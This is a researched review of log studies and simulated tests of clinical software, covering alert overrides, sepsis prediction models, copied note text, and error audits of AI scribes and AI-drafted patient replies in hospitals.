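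Spector and colleagues defend the retract-and-reorder measure by arguing that caught and uncaught errors have the same causes. That is reasonable for comparing two screen designs, and several trials have used the measure that way. But a rising rate within one hospital is hard to interpret. Doctors may be making more mistakes, or they may be noticing them sooner, so more of them fall inside the ten-minute window.

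The same method works for other errors. In 2018, clinicians in Adelman's health system placed 21.4 million orders and cancelled 385,965 of them within 30 minutes. In 29% of the cancellations, the clinician reordered for the same patient with one detail changed, such as the dose, the frequency or the route, which indicates the type of error. A preliminary check confirmed 130 of 151 events flagged as wrong-frequency errors. But 68% of the cancelled orders fitted neither this pattern nor the wrong-patient one, and the log alone does not show which of those were mistakes and which were changes of mind.

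### Warnings that almost everyone dismisses

Ignored warnings are easier to count, because the software records both the alert and what the user did next. *Analysis of Electronic Medication Orders with Large Overdoses* (Kirkendall, Kouril and colleagues, 2014) examined all 5,402,504 drug orders placed at a children's hospital over two years. About 8% of orders produced a visible alert, and a quarter of those alerts concerned an overdose. Users corrected the order in only 4% to 10% of cases. Trainees responded more often than senior colleagues.

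Users were even less likely to act when the overdose was larger, possibly because a warning about an absurd dose looks like a fault in the warning. The team traced the extreme cases, those more than 100 times the recommended dose, to eight causes, each of which could be remedied through system design. The San Francisco order for 38 tablets would have counted as large but not extreme, and the doctor and pharmacist who clicked past its warnings did what most users in the study did.

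Adult hospitals have similar figures. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, studied alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, from January to June 2023. They looked at about 1,500 kinds of alert that interrupt the user's work, leaving out the familiar ones about drug interactions and allergies. Just 11 kinds produced nearly half of all the overrides. Users overrode those 11 about 95% of the time and the remaining kinds about 75% of the time. A panel of clinicians and technical staff explained why the worst ones failed:

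| Alert | Times shown in six months | Override rate | Why users dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home medicines not verified | 303,166 | 99% | It appears if a doctor opens the list before the pharmacist has finished with it |
| Patient may have suicidal thoughts | 141,431 | 98% | A listed diagnosis such as depression triggers it, whatever the reason for admission |
| Plan early for discharge | 120,552 | 86% | Regulations require an interruption |

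The second row is the most worrying, because that alert covers a danger nurses do need to know about. The rule works as its builders specified but shows the warning for the wrong patients, which makes it an interaction failure.

Clinicians override alerts both for good reasons and out of habit, so a high override rate does not prove that they have stopped reading them. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) lists duplicate messages, known exceptions and justified clinical decisions among the reasons for overriding an alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes the danger that many false warnings will make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the true ones.

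Overrides of a better-targeted alert suggest a way to tell whether clinicians are reading alerts or dismissing them by reflex. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about common painkillers in patients whose genes make them clear the drugs slowly. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of the 2,361 alerts, or 63%. The study's figures work out to an override rate of 60% when the patient had already taken such a painkiller and about 4% when the patient had not. Reflexive clicking would not produce a gap that wide. Clinicians seem to have read the alerts and judged, rightly or wrongly, that patients who had taken the drug before could take it again.

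### The sepsis model and its second version

Some warnings come from a statistical model that estimates risk rather than from a fixed rule. The best-known example in US hospitals is Epic's model for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers compared the model's stored scores with what later happened to the patients, most prominently in a validation published in 2021, and found it much less useful than its wide adoption suggested.

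The standard measure is the chance that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the external validations. One suspected flaw was the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input, since a doctor who has ordered antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

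Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions at four US health systems. The old version ran in the background while the new one triggered alerts, so both scored the same 227,091 hospital visits.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
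| Design | Fixed formula for all hospitals | Decision trees adjusted to each hospital's past patients |
| Chance of ranking a sepsis patient higher | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, if the model catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |
| Users in August 2025 | More than 100 organisations | 95 organisations (731 hospitals) |

Version 2 was better at every site, but between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that used another hospital's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. The results slightly overstate the model's performance because the study left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. At one site, those patients made up 30% of the cases. More surprisingly,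 the last row of the table shows that three years after version 2 came out, more organisations were using the earlier version, which outside researchers had found inadequate.

### Half the words in the chart

Logs and stored notes also show how text is repeated from one note to another. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. It counted a word as duplicated if it was part of a ten-word run that had already appeared in a note about the same patient. By that test, 50.1% of all the words were duplicates, and the share rose from 33% in 2015 to 54% in 2020. Slightly under half of the duplicated text came from another author's note.

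A duplicated sentence may still be true. The researchers argue that copying is a sensible response to software that requires a new document at every visit, because old facts soon become hard to find if nobody repeats them. Their search counted some shared template wording as copying and missed anything a writer had rephrased.

*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) examines notes from an intensive care unit in Oregon, where Epic had recorded whether each character was typed, pasted or filled in by a template. Between 2017 and 2022, the pasted share of trainee doctors' notes rose from 42% to 56%, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. A reviewer checked the pasted text in 173 notes against drug charts, laboratory results and other sources, and found errors in 86% of the notes, with an average of three per note. One note included a statement,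 pasted from two days earlier, that there was no new imaging, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past day.

The 86% depends heavily on what the reviewer counted as an error. Of the 521 errors, 61% were omissions, such as an antibiotic on the drug chart that the pasted plan did not mention. A doctor who typed the plan from scratch might have left it out too, and the only reviewer did not check typed text for comparison. The typed parts of each note were also hidden during the review, so some of the missing facts may have been there. Without the omissions, the count falls to 201 wrong or outdated statements, a little more than one per note. Only the outdated statements became more common as the share of pasted text rose, and they are the errors one would most expect copying to cause.

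### A reminder that stopped for years

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, can damage the thyroid, so Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a rule that reminded doctors to test patients who took it. The rule identified the drug by an internal code, and the reminder stopped working when somebody changed that code in another system. According to ThinkReliability, a consultancy that analysed the case, the failure lasted from 2009 to February 2013.

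Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated this case and three others at the same hospital in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. PSNet's summary of the paper lists the causes as software updates, differences in codes, rules that staff had accidentally switched on or off, and problems in connected systems. The hospital's doctors were unlikely to notice the failures, because the screen also shows no reminder when a patient needs no test. Somebody can find such a failure in the logs by counting how often each rule fires and investigating any sudden fall.

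Such failures are common. Wright and colleagues surveyed doctors who oversee hospital software. *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says* (Miliard) reports that 93% of them had seen at least one malfunction and two thirds saw them every year. The survey had only 29 respondents, who could report only the failures that somebody had found. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), a later study across several organisations and EHR brands, found the same patterns recurring, including problems with updated codes and faults that appeared during upgrades or when staff moved rules from one computing environment to another.

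Alerts can also change their behaviour when nobody has edited the software. In April 2023 a Mayo Clinic alert about missing isolation precautions suddenly began firing much more often. Technical staff found no error in the rule and no recent edit. Around that time the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and the rule no longer matched conditions at the clinic. A chart of daily alert counts revealed the problem, which monitoring software updates alone would have missed.

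### What clinicians do with an AI draft

The log studies of AI assistants mostly concern drafted replies to patients' portal messages, because the software can store both the draft and the message the clinician sent. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports on the largest of the early pilots, run at the University of Colorado's health system between September 2023 and March 2024. A model produced 21,323 drafts, and staff used 2,596 of them, or 12%. When asked whether the drafts rarely needed significant edits, only 5 of 43 clinicians who had received them agreed.

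*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers several such pilots. In one, clinicians used 20% of the drafts and spent as long reading and writing as before. In another, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but 17 nurses had joined the 27 doctors by then, and nurses may receive messages that suit the tool better. Clinicians in that pilot sent only 2.6% of the drafts unchanged or nearly unchanged. In a third, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying, and they sent longer messages.

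These pilots used GPT-4, a model from 2023, so their percentages are out of date. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of drafted replies published up to September 2025. It describes the same pattern of low use, near-universal editing and inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. The AMA survey suggests that the share of doctors who use such drafts has since doubled, and better drafts may have changed how people handle them.

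The extra reading time is mildly reassuring. A doctor who reads the patient's message and then a draft, and who edits nearly everything before sending it, is still doing the checking that over-reliance would remove. The extra reading also helps explain why the drafts saved so little time.

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (2026), a study of logs from a network of emergency departments, found less copied-forward text in notes written with an AI scribe, as one would expect from a tool that starts from the conversation and not from yesterday's note. The study did not check whether the notes were accurate, so the scribe may have introduced new errors even if it carried forward fewer old ones.

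AI replies can still pass on old mistakes. The Colorado team made its drafts more useful by giving the model the assessment and plan from the clinician's last note. In the Oregon intensive care unit, 450 of the 521 copying errors were in that part of the note. Outpatient notes may well have fewer errors, but a model given an outdated plan can reword it as friendly advice to the patient, and a search for duplicated text would not find it.

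The Colorado project is also a small example of silent change. Its team rewrote the model's instructions several times, and each rewrite could change the drafts that clinicians received while their screens stayed the same. A hospital can keep a record of its own instructions, but it depends on the vendor to learn that the underlying model has changed. Researchers could compare the two sepsis models because each had a version number and both could run at once. In Hu and colleagues' summary, the live pilots identify their model only as "GPT-4", a name that covers several releases, while one laboratory study gives a dated version. If the log doesn't store a version with each draft, a hospital that sees editing suddenly fall can't tell whether the drafts improved or the staff got careless. Usage logs also can't show how often vendors tell hospitals about such changes, so researchers would need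 to check contracts and release notes.

### Sent without a change

A patient in Colorado wrote that her hot flashes had subsided. The draft reply said that this was good news and encouraged her to continue the plant-based diet and exercise. If her doctor sends it unchanged, the log will show an unedited draft, whether the doctor read every word and agreed or clicked "send" without looking.

The time a draft stays open is only weak evidence that a doctor read it. A doctor can read three sentences in a few seconds, and a draft left open for five minutes may mean careful thought or a phone call. Edits don't prove that someone read the whole draft either, because a person can change the greeting and skip the rest. The quality of the prose doesn't help the reader much in spotting errors. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* (2026) warns that otherwise acceptable text can contain an unsupported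 statement, and that a summary can omit details such as uncertainty or timing.

The share of drafts left unedited becomes harder to interpret as the tools improve. More drafts will be correct without edits, and people who keep finding them correct will have less reason to check. Both changes raise the share. If a hospital reported a rise from 3% to 60%, its log would be consistent with better drafts, less checking, or both.

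A measure modelled on retract-and-reorder would count each time a clinician signs an AI-drafted note or sends an AI-drafted reply and soon afterwards changes a clinical fact in it, such as a drug, a dose, a diagnosis, the side of the body or the word "no". As with orders, the changed fact would show the type of error, and the denominator would be every AI draft that clinicians signed or sent. Interviewers would phone a sample of the clinicians within hours to learn how many of the changes corrected real errors and why the clinicians had missed them.

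The time limit would need testing, because a mistake in a note usually has less immediate consequences than a wrong order, and people may take days to notice it. A second count, of clinical facts that the clinician corrected before signing, would measure how often people catch errors in the drafts. If corrections moved from before signing to after it while the model stayed the same, that would be a fairly strong sign that people had stopped reading the drafts carefully. Neither count would include errors that nobody corrects.

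The existing measure of wrong-patient orders may miss errors made by agents that place orders. The search that Spector and colleagues describe excludes computer-generated orders and requires the same clinician to place, cancel and reorder. If an agent orders a drug for the wrong patient under its own account and a doctor cancels it, the event may fail both conditions. Hospitals that adopt agents would then see their measured wrong-patient rate fall, whether or not errors became less common. They can avoid this by logging the agent and the person who instructed it as a pair, and by counting corrections by either.

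### Where the log ends

A log records only what people do through the software, so it does not show when a conversation failed to take place. It also leaves out most harm, which is why Kneifati-Hayek and colleagues needed a separate state register to find the three patients who had received radiation meant for someone else. Rates depend on choices such as the ten-minute window, and one of the NQF reviewers doubted that comparisons between hospitals were meaningful, because each installation has its own weaknesses. For AI drafts, nobody can count the edits unless the vendor keeps the original text.

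Within those limits, logs provide stronger evidence about health records than any source discussed so far. They show that wrong selections, overridden warnings and silent changes are routine in well-run hospitals, and how often the first two happen. For AI assistants, there is little log evidence yet on wrong selections, and chat and drafting tools show users few alerts to ignore. The case for silent changes in these tools still rests on how the tools work.

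Copied errors seem likely to recur in a changed form. Scribes in emergency departments reduced word-for-word copying, the oldest way these errors spread, but drafts that start from the last note can also carry errors forward. The early message pilots suggest that over-reliance may not recur widely, since clinicians ignored most drafts and edited nearly all the others. Over-reliance keeps its grade of "seen in practice" because patients have found uncorrected errors in scribe notes.

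## Tests with planted errors and simulated patients

Logs record the errors that somebody corrected. To count the errors that nobody catches, a researcher has to know the right answer in advance, and the simplest way is to plant the mistakes. The researcher orders penicillin for an invented patient with a penicillin allergy, or puts a wrong dose into a drafted letter, and then sees whether the software flags the error or the reader notices it. These tests harm no patients, and the researcher knows how many errors there were to catch.

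US hospitals have tested their ordering software with planted errors and simulated patients since 2009. Tests of AI assistants are newer, and their results depend much more on who counts the errors and how.

### Dangerous orders for invented patients

The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that large US employers founded in 2000 to make hospitals safer, runs the main test of order entry. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A hospital downloads a set of made-up patients, each with diagnoses and laboratory results, and enters them into its own EHR as if it had admitted them. A clinician who knows the software then orders drugs for them. Almost all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a drug injured or killed someone. The clinician records every warning or block, and the hospital's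 score is the share of dangerous orders that triggered one. Leapfrog mixes in harmless orders so that a hospital cannot do well by warning about everything.

The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, when about a third of the dangerous orders still went through without a warning. Hospitals did well on simple checks, and by 2018 their software caught 98.4% of orders for drugs to which the patient was allergic. They did badly when the software had to connect the drug to something else in the chart. Only 33.2% of orders that were unsafe because of the patient's diagnosis produced a warning, up from 20.4%. A blood thinner for Mr Boyd, the invented patient with a bleeding ulcer, belongs in that category, but his case was harder than the test because nobody had entered his ulcer as a coded diagnosis.

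Hospitals choose whether to take the test, and the number taking it grew from 157 to 1,812 over the decade, so some of the rise in scores may come from a change in which hospitals took part. Classen and colleagues think hospitals that volunteer probably care more about safety than the rest. If so, safety nationwide was worse than in the hospitals tested.

Much of the shortfall comes from hospitals' own settings. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) reports results of the test on Medi-Span, a commercial database that supplies drug warnings to many brands of EHR. With every warning switched on, as it ships, Medi-Span scored 94%. Hospitals using it in 2018 averaged 65.7%, with scores from 24.2% to 100%. Medi-Span caught every order that was unsafe for the patient's age, while the hospitals caught 22%. The brand of EHR explained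 about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

Two of the five researchers work for the company that makes Medi-Span, and that company benefits from a finding that the hospitals are at fault. The numbers are still hard to explain any other way, but they don't show that the hospitals chose badly. Clinicians already override most alerts, and a hospital that switched on everything in Medi-Span would give them even more. Leapfrog's harmless orders do little to prevent excessive alerts, since it disqualifies fewer than 1% of hospitals a year for too many warnings or for exceeding the six-hour limit. The test also stops when the warning appears, so a hospital could score 100% with alerts that its doctors dismiss unread.

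Recent scores average about 75%, according to Co and colleagues. That figure is not exactly comparable with earlier scores, because from 2020 Leapfrog changed the test's content and scoring and dropped the allergy orders, which nearly every hospital caught. The Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) reports that 66% of hospitals met its order-entry standard in 2018 and 90% in 2025. These are shares of hospitals whose ordering systems work as intended in simulated tests, as Becker's Hospital Review's *What’s driving hospitals’ medication safety advances?* explains, not shares of dangerous orders caught. The 2018 figure nearly matches that year's average score by coincidence. With an average score of about 75%, many hospitals that meet the standard must still let some dangerous orders through.

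### Old errors, entered again

Another way to test order entry is to try to repeat errors that staff have already reported. One group of doctors and pharmacists began with 63,040 medication errors, reported between 2003 and 2010, that the reporters had linked to order entry. They read 10,060 of the reports and turned the recurring problems into 21 test orders. They then asked one or two ordinary users, mostly doctors, at each of 16 sites to enter the orders for test patients. The sites used 13 different ordering systems.

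The users placed 298 of the 375 wrong orders. Of these, 201 went through at once or after a small adjustment, with no warning. Three quarters of the attempts to order 60 millilitres of insulin succeeded. Doctors prescribe insulin in units, and at the usual strength 60 millilitres contains 6,000 units, enough to kill many people. The systems gave no specific warning in over a third of the attempts to order a thyroid drug at 1,000 times the right dose.

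The users knew the orders were wrong and had instructions to place them anyway, using whatever tricks they would normally use to get an order through. The results therefore measure how hard the software makes it to place a wrong order, not how often doctors make such mistakes or how often a pharmacist would catch them.

One system gave no warnings at all. Its hospital had switched off every alert for an upgrade several months earlier and never switched them back on, and nobody noticed until the researchers arrived. This is the clearest silent change in any of the tests. As with Boston's amiodarone reminder, nothing on the doctors' screens showed the change.

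### The same order at four hospitals

Tests of software alone miss the errors people make while using it. Borycki, Kushniruk and Carvalho (2013), in *A Methodology for Validating Safety Heuristics Using Clinical Simulations*, drew up 38 safety rules for health software from published cases of error, then had an expert check a real EHR against them. The expert could apply only 13 by looking at the screens. The other 25 concerned how the software behaves during a task, so checking them would take realistic scenarios or real users.

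*A usability and safety analysis of electronic health records* (2018) compared emergency doctors doing the same tasks at four US health systems, two with Epic's software and two with Cerner's. At each site, 12 to 15 doctors worked through six scenarios while researchers recorded their keystrokes, clicks and screens. For some tasks, the average time differed ninefold and the number of clicks eightfold.

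The share of doctors who made a mistake also varied by site, from 0% to 30% when ordering Tylenol, a common painkiller, and from 16.7% to 50% when ordering a drug taken in gradually falling doses. Each site had so few doctors that one person's mistake changed the rate by seven or eight points, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages. Falling doses also caused trouble in the re-entry test, where users had problems with more than half of the complicated but correct orders, and for the pharmacist in the VA's bar-code study.

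Like the Medi-Span comparison, these results support the conclusion that hospitals that buy the same product end up with different software, because each one sets up its own menus, defaults and warnings. A vendor's test of its own product is therefore weak evidence of how it performs at any particular hospital. The same may apply to AI assistants, which hospitals connect to different records and set up with different instructions.

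### Three scribes, 142 consultations

The most detailed test of AI scribes is *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026), in which three commercial scribes wrote notes on the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recorded British GP consultations between real clinicians and actors, and 45 were simulated visits to US clinics. The researchers wrote the other 40 themselves, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to get wrong. Two of the scribes listened to audio. The third, Scribe A, received transcripts and wrote two notes in different formats for each consultation, which brought the total to 565.

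Finding the errors took three steps, all of which used AI models:

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times. It looked for one known type of error on each of eleven readings, and for anything else on the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep.
2. Two models, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared each of the 5,898 with the full transcript. Their instructions were to reject the error if there was any defensible way to do so.
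3. If the two disagreed, a third model decided.

The panel upheld 618 errors in 177 notes (31.3% of the total). Because the same error could turn up in more than one reading, the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. The table shows some of the error types.

| What the scribe did | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got allergies or medicines wrong, or left them out | 111 | 33 | Ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug |
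| Invented a name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Left out the diagnosis | 53 | 22 | The clinician suggested gastroenteritis, and the note gave only the advice |
| Wrote up an examination that never took place | 42 | 10 | A telephone call produced a physical examination |
| Recorded a planned test as done | 32 | 11 | An ECG still to be booked became one performed that day |
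| Recorded a cancelled treatment as given | 11 | 1 | A thumb splint the clinician had decided against |

Scribes B and C both recorded what patients said over the telephone as findings that a clinician had observed. On one call, the clinician says aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot, yet the note has a physical examination section that describes the rash. A colleague who reads the note later cannot tell that no clinician saw the rash, and may therefore decide against a visit.

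In the thumb splint case, the clinician suggests a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately switches to a wrist brace. In one note, the scribe wrote "Thumb spica applied", recording the withdrawn suggestion as the final decision. All 11 findings come from this one consultation and amount to about two distinct errors, so the case shows that scribes can fail in this way but not how often they do.

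Some of the rarer invented details could be dangerous. In a consultation about chest pain, the recording did not pick up the patient's answer to a question about allergies, but Scribe B's note lists an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who trusted that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

The share of flawed notes was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. Fox and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking, because Scribe A worked from transcripts and so avoided errors from poor audio. The scribes also had no access to patient records, from which a hospital's own system might have filled in the name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the overall rate from 31.3% to 24.8%. The planted traps did not inflate the overall rate, since the scenarios with traps had a rate of 18.3%, while notes on recorded GP consultations had the highest,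 at 43.4%.

All of these are component faults. The audit did not test whether a clinician would have caught them before signing.

### The instruction that changed the count

Fox and colleagues then asked how much of the 31.3% came from the scribes and how much from the way they had counted. They had Claude Opus 5 reassess a fifth of the notes, which contained 1,295 of the possible errors, changing only the instruction. The original, strict instruction told the model to reject an error if it could be defended as a paraphrase, a normal convention or a reasonable inference, if it did not matter clinically, or if the model was in doubt. The new, lenient instruction asked whether a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

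| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and the tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction from strict to lenient raised the share of errors the reviewer upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Under the lenient instruction, the same model accepted 902 errors it had rejected under the strict one, and rejected none it had accepted. Changing the model while keeping the strict instruction also made a difference, since GPT-5.5 alone would have flagged twice as many notes.

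The review standard, meaning the rule for deciding what counts as an error, determined whether scribes were found to get about a quarter of notes wrong or nearly all of them. Fox and colleagues say that neither figure is the true rate. Their check on the panel suggests that practising clinicians' judgments are closer to the standard that gives the higher figure. A doctor on the research team and an independent clinician reviewed samples without knowing what the panel had decided. They upheld 32 of the 33 errors that the panel had accepted, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected ones they saw to be real. Those 13 came from errors that the panel had rated important before rejecting them. The two reviewers rejected only one of the 46 items, so clinicians may also tend to agree with whatever a researcher presents as a possible error.

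The strict instruction also affects which errors are upheld. The panel upheld 32.2% of wrong-dose findings, which a reviewer can check against the transcript, but only 6.1% of omissions, which require judging whether the missing fact should have been in the note. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, a quarter were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, though a doctor in a hurry might still miss an allergy that isn't listed under "allergies".

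The researchers sell tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in persuading hospitals that evaluation is difficult and important. But they have published their prompts, and the experiment on the instruction is easy to repeat. Research teams at two vendors have reported similar swings. One team cut the share of its notes flagged for invented content from 35.2% to 9.1% by counting reasonable clinical inferences as supported.

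### Why the audits disagree

Most of the earlier scribe audits that Fox and colleagues summarise found that omissions were the main problem. When Biro's team had junior doctors read scripted consultations to two commercial products, omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Anderson's team tested five products and found a share of 76.3%. In Fox and colleagues' own study, the share was 23.1%. Their panel rejected most reported omissions, which lowers the share, so the figure does not show that newer scribes leave out less.

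Error rates depend as much on the unit of counting as on the standard. Taylor's team asked doctors to assess 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found accidental omissions in 18%. Fox and colleagues, also counting by note, found them in 15.4%. The close match is mildly reassuring, although Taylor's doctors were judging notes they were about to use and may have missed some. In another study, doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. This may be consistent with a rate of one note in three, because if errors were equally likely in every sentence, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain one.

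Ratwani of MedStar Health told Healthcare Innovation that his group's evaluations of scribes found several errors in every consultation. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, more than half the notes had no upheld errors. Both could be right, since the lenient reviewer found 8.9 errors per note. The wide range is a problem for NHS England, whose guidance requires hospitals and practices to obtain each supplier's error rate. No agreed standard exists for telling a low rate based on a lenient definition of error from a high rate based on an honest one, and a supplier can comply with either.

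### Drafted replies and the doctor's own style

The same dispute affects tests of drafted replies to patients. In July 2026 Dartmouth researchers presented a study of 146,000 messages between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. They had six models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, draft replies and compared the drafts with clinicians' actual replies. Shryock (2026), in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that the drafts often ran too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) concludes that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would have spent writing the reply.

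Here, drafts are judged by how closely they match the reply a doctor would write. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much editing they need, but it counts a good reply in a different style as a poor one and treats the doctor's own reply as correct even when it was hasty. Training a model on an individual doctor's past messages made the drafts 33% more accurate by this measure and cut editing time by 26%. Some of that gain could come from imitating the doctor's habits, good or bad. Guo and colleagues report that when people rate replies for clarity and information instead, they often rate AI drafts as highly as clinicians' own replies, or higher.

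Reviewers who judge the same drafts also disagree. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, had two doctors assess 201 drafts from GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. The doctors' separate judgements agreed only moderately. They found only faults in 27.4% of the drafts, only strengths in 26.4%, and a mixture in the rest. Six clinicians had taken part in the hospital's pilot of the tool. Two dropped out, and the other four all voted against adopting it.

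*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, compared a doctor with two automated checkers on 100 drafts. The doctor found errors in 57 of them, and the checkers in 43 and 36. The researchers deliberately included a large share of drafts that software had already flagged, so the 57% is not an error rate for ordinary drafts. The better checker, which could look up how clinicians had answered similar messages, chose exactly the same error labels as the doctor for half the drafts.

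### Whether doctors notice

In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device, and that ruling depends on the review. Planted errors can test whether the review works.

Ratwani told Healthcare Innovation that in simulations, 75% of doctors missed an error in an AI-drafted reply. He concluded that people are poor at watching for such errors and that a human reader is not always a reliable safeguard.

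He was probably describing an experiment by Biro and colleagues, published in 2025. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, says that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately. If that is the range across the four errors, the failure rate was 65% to 75%, and Ratwani's figure is the top of that range. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error. Even so, three quarters of them rated the drafts as safe.

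The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts without changing a word. Since 65% to 75% of the doctors failed to fix the errors, roughly three in ten must have edited the draft and left the error in place. The heavy editing in the early message pilots should therefore reassure hospitals less.

The experiment is small. If 15 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true share among all such doctors could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. The experiment also had no group of doctors who wrote replies without a draft, so it can't show how much of the failure was over-reliance. Some doctors may not have known the correct answer and would have made the same mistake without a draft. A randomised experiment could separate over-reliance from lack of knowledge by giving some doctors a flawed draft, some a correct one and some none. If doctors with a flawed draft did worse than doctors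 with no draft, the difference would be the harm done by relying on it.

Less direct evidence supports the same conclusion. Fox and colleagues report that a scribe company's researchers had clinicians check a set of AI notes without help, and the clinicians found errors in 6.2% of them. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. Either the clinicians missed about three quarters of the flawed notes, which would match Ratwani's figure, or the software raised many false alarms. The strict and lenient instructions show how easily such false alarms could happen.

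Software could in principle do the checking that people do badly, but so far it is weak at finding omissions, which human readers also struggle to catch. In a companion study, Fox and colleagues tested AI models as checkers, using a score on which 0.5 is no better than chance. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered facts from clean ones, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact was missing. The best method, which listed the facts in the transcript and looked for each one in the note, caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean notes. A checker that raises false alarms also gives staff one more warning to get used to dismissing.

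### Twenty notes a day

Multiplying the two best-known figures gives only a rough estimate of how many flawed notes a GP signs. Suppose she signs 20 scribe notes in a day. If 31.3% contain an error, about six are flawed. If she misses 75% of the flaws, she signs about five flawed notes a day, or roughly a hundred in a working month. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Flawed drafts out of 20 | Signed with the flaw |
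|---|---|---|
| 31.3% flawed, 75% missed | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| The patient record prevents invented names and dates (24.8% flawed) | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 alone counts the errors, still strictly (54.8%) | 11.0 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 counts leniently (96.5%) | 19.3 | 14.5 |
| Doctors miss 65% of flaws | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| Doctors miss only 25% of flaws (a guess) | 6.3 | 1.6 |

The estimate ranges from fewer than two notes a day to more than fourteen, mostly depending on the review standard. The lenient standard gives a poor measure of danger because it counts trivial faults that a doctor might reasonably leave uncorrected.

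The 75% is the weaker of the two figures because it comes from messages, not notes. A GP who signs a note has just spoken to the patient, and would surely notice if it gave the wrong sex. The last row allows for that, but nobody has measured the figure for notes, and a GP who signs the whole morning's notes at lunchtime may remember less than she thinks. But notes are longer than messages, and flawed ones often contain more than one error. Fox and colleagues reported 265 distinct errors in 177 notes, about 1.5 each. If a note has two errors and the doctor has a 25% chance of catching each, she catches both only about 6% of the time, so the calculation may understate how many flawed notes she signs.

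Multiplying the figures also assumes that doctors are equally likely to miss every kind of error. They probably catch absurd errors and miss plausible ones, such as a planned ECG recorded as done. In the audit, 476 of the 618 findings received the highest grade for clinical importance, meaning that they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. But the filters had removed most minor errors before the grading, and a note that could mislead the next doctor does not always do so.

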